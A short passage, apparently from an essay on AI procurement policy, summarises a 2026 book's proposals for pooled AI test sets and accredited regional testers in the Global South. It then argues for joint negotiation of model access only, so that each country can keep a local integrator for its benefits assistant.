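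*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) suggests that countries in the Global South pool their test sets and methods and that regional bodies accredit the testers. It also argues that requirements for independent evaluation in large public contracts would create work for local testing firms and would survive changes of government better than separate AI laws.

Joint purchasing can exclude local suppliers, because a contract for ten countries may be too large for any of them to bid on. The buyers could instead negotiate together only for access to a model, where their combined size matters most, and let each country hire its own integrator to build the benefits assistant. Each ministry would then still have a nearby supplier that is small enough to need its business.
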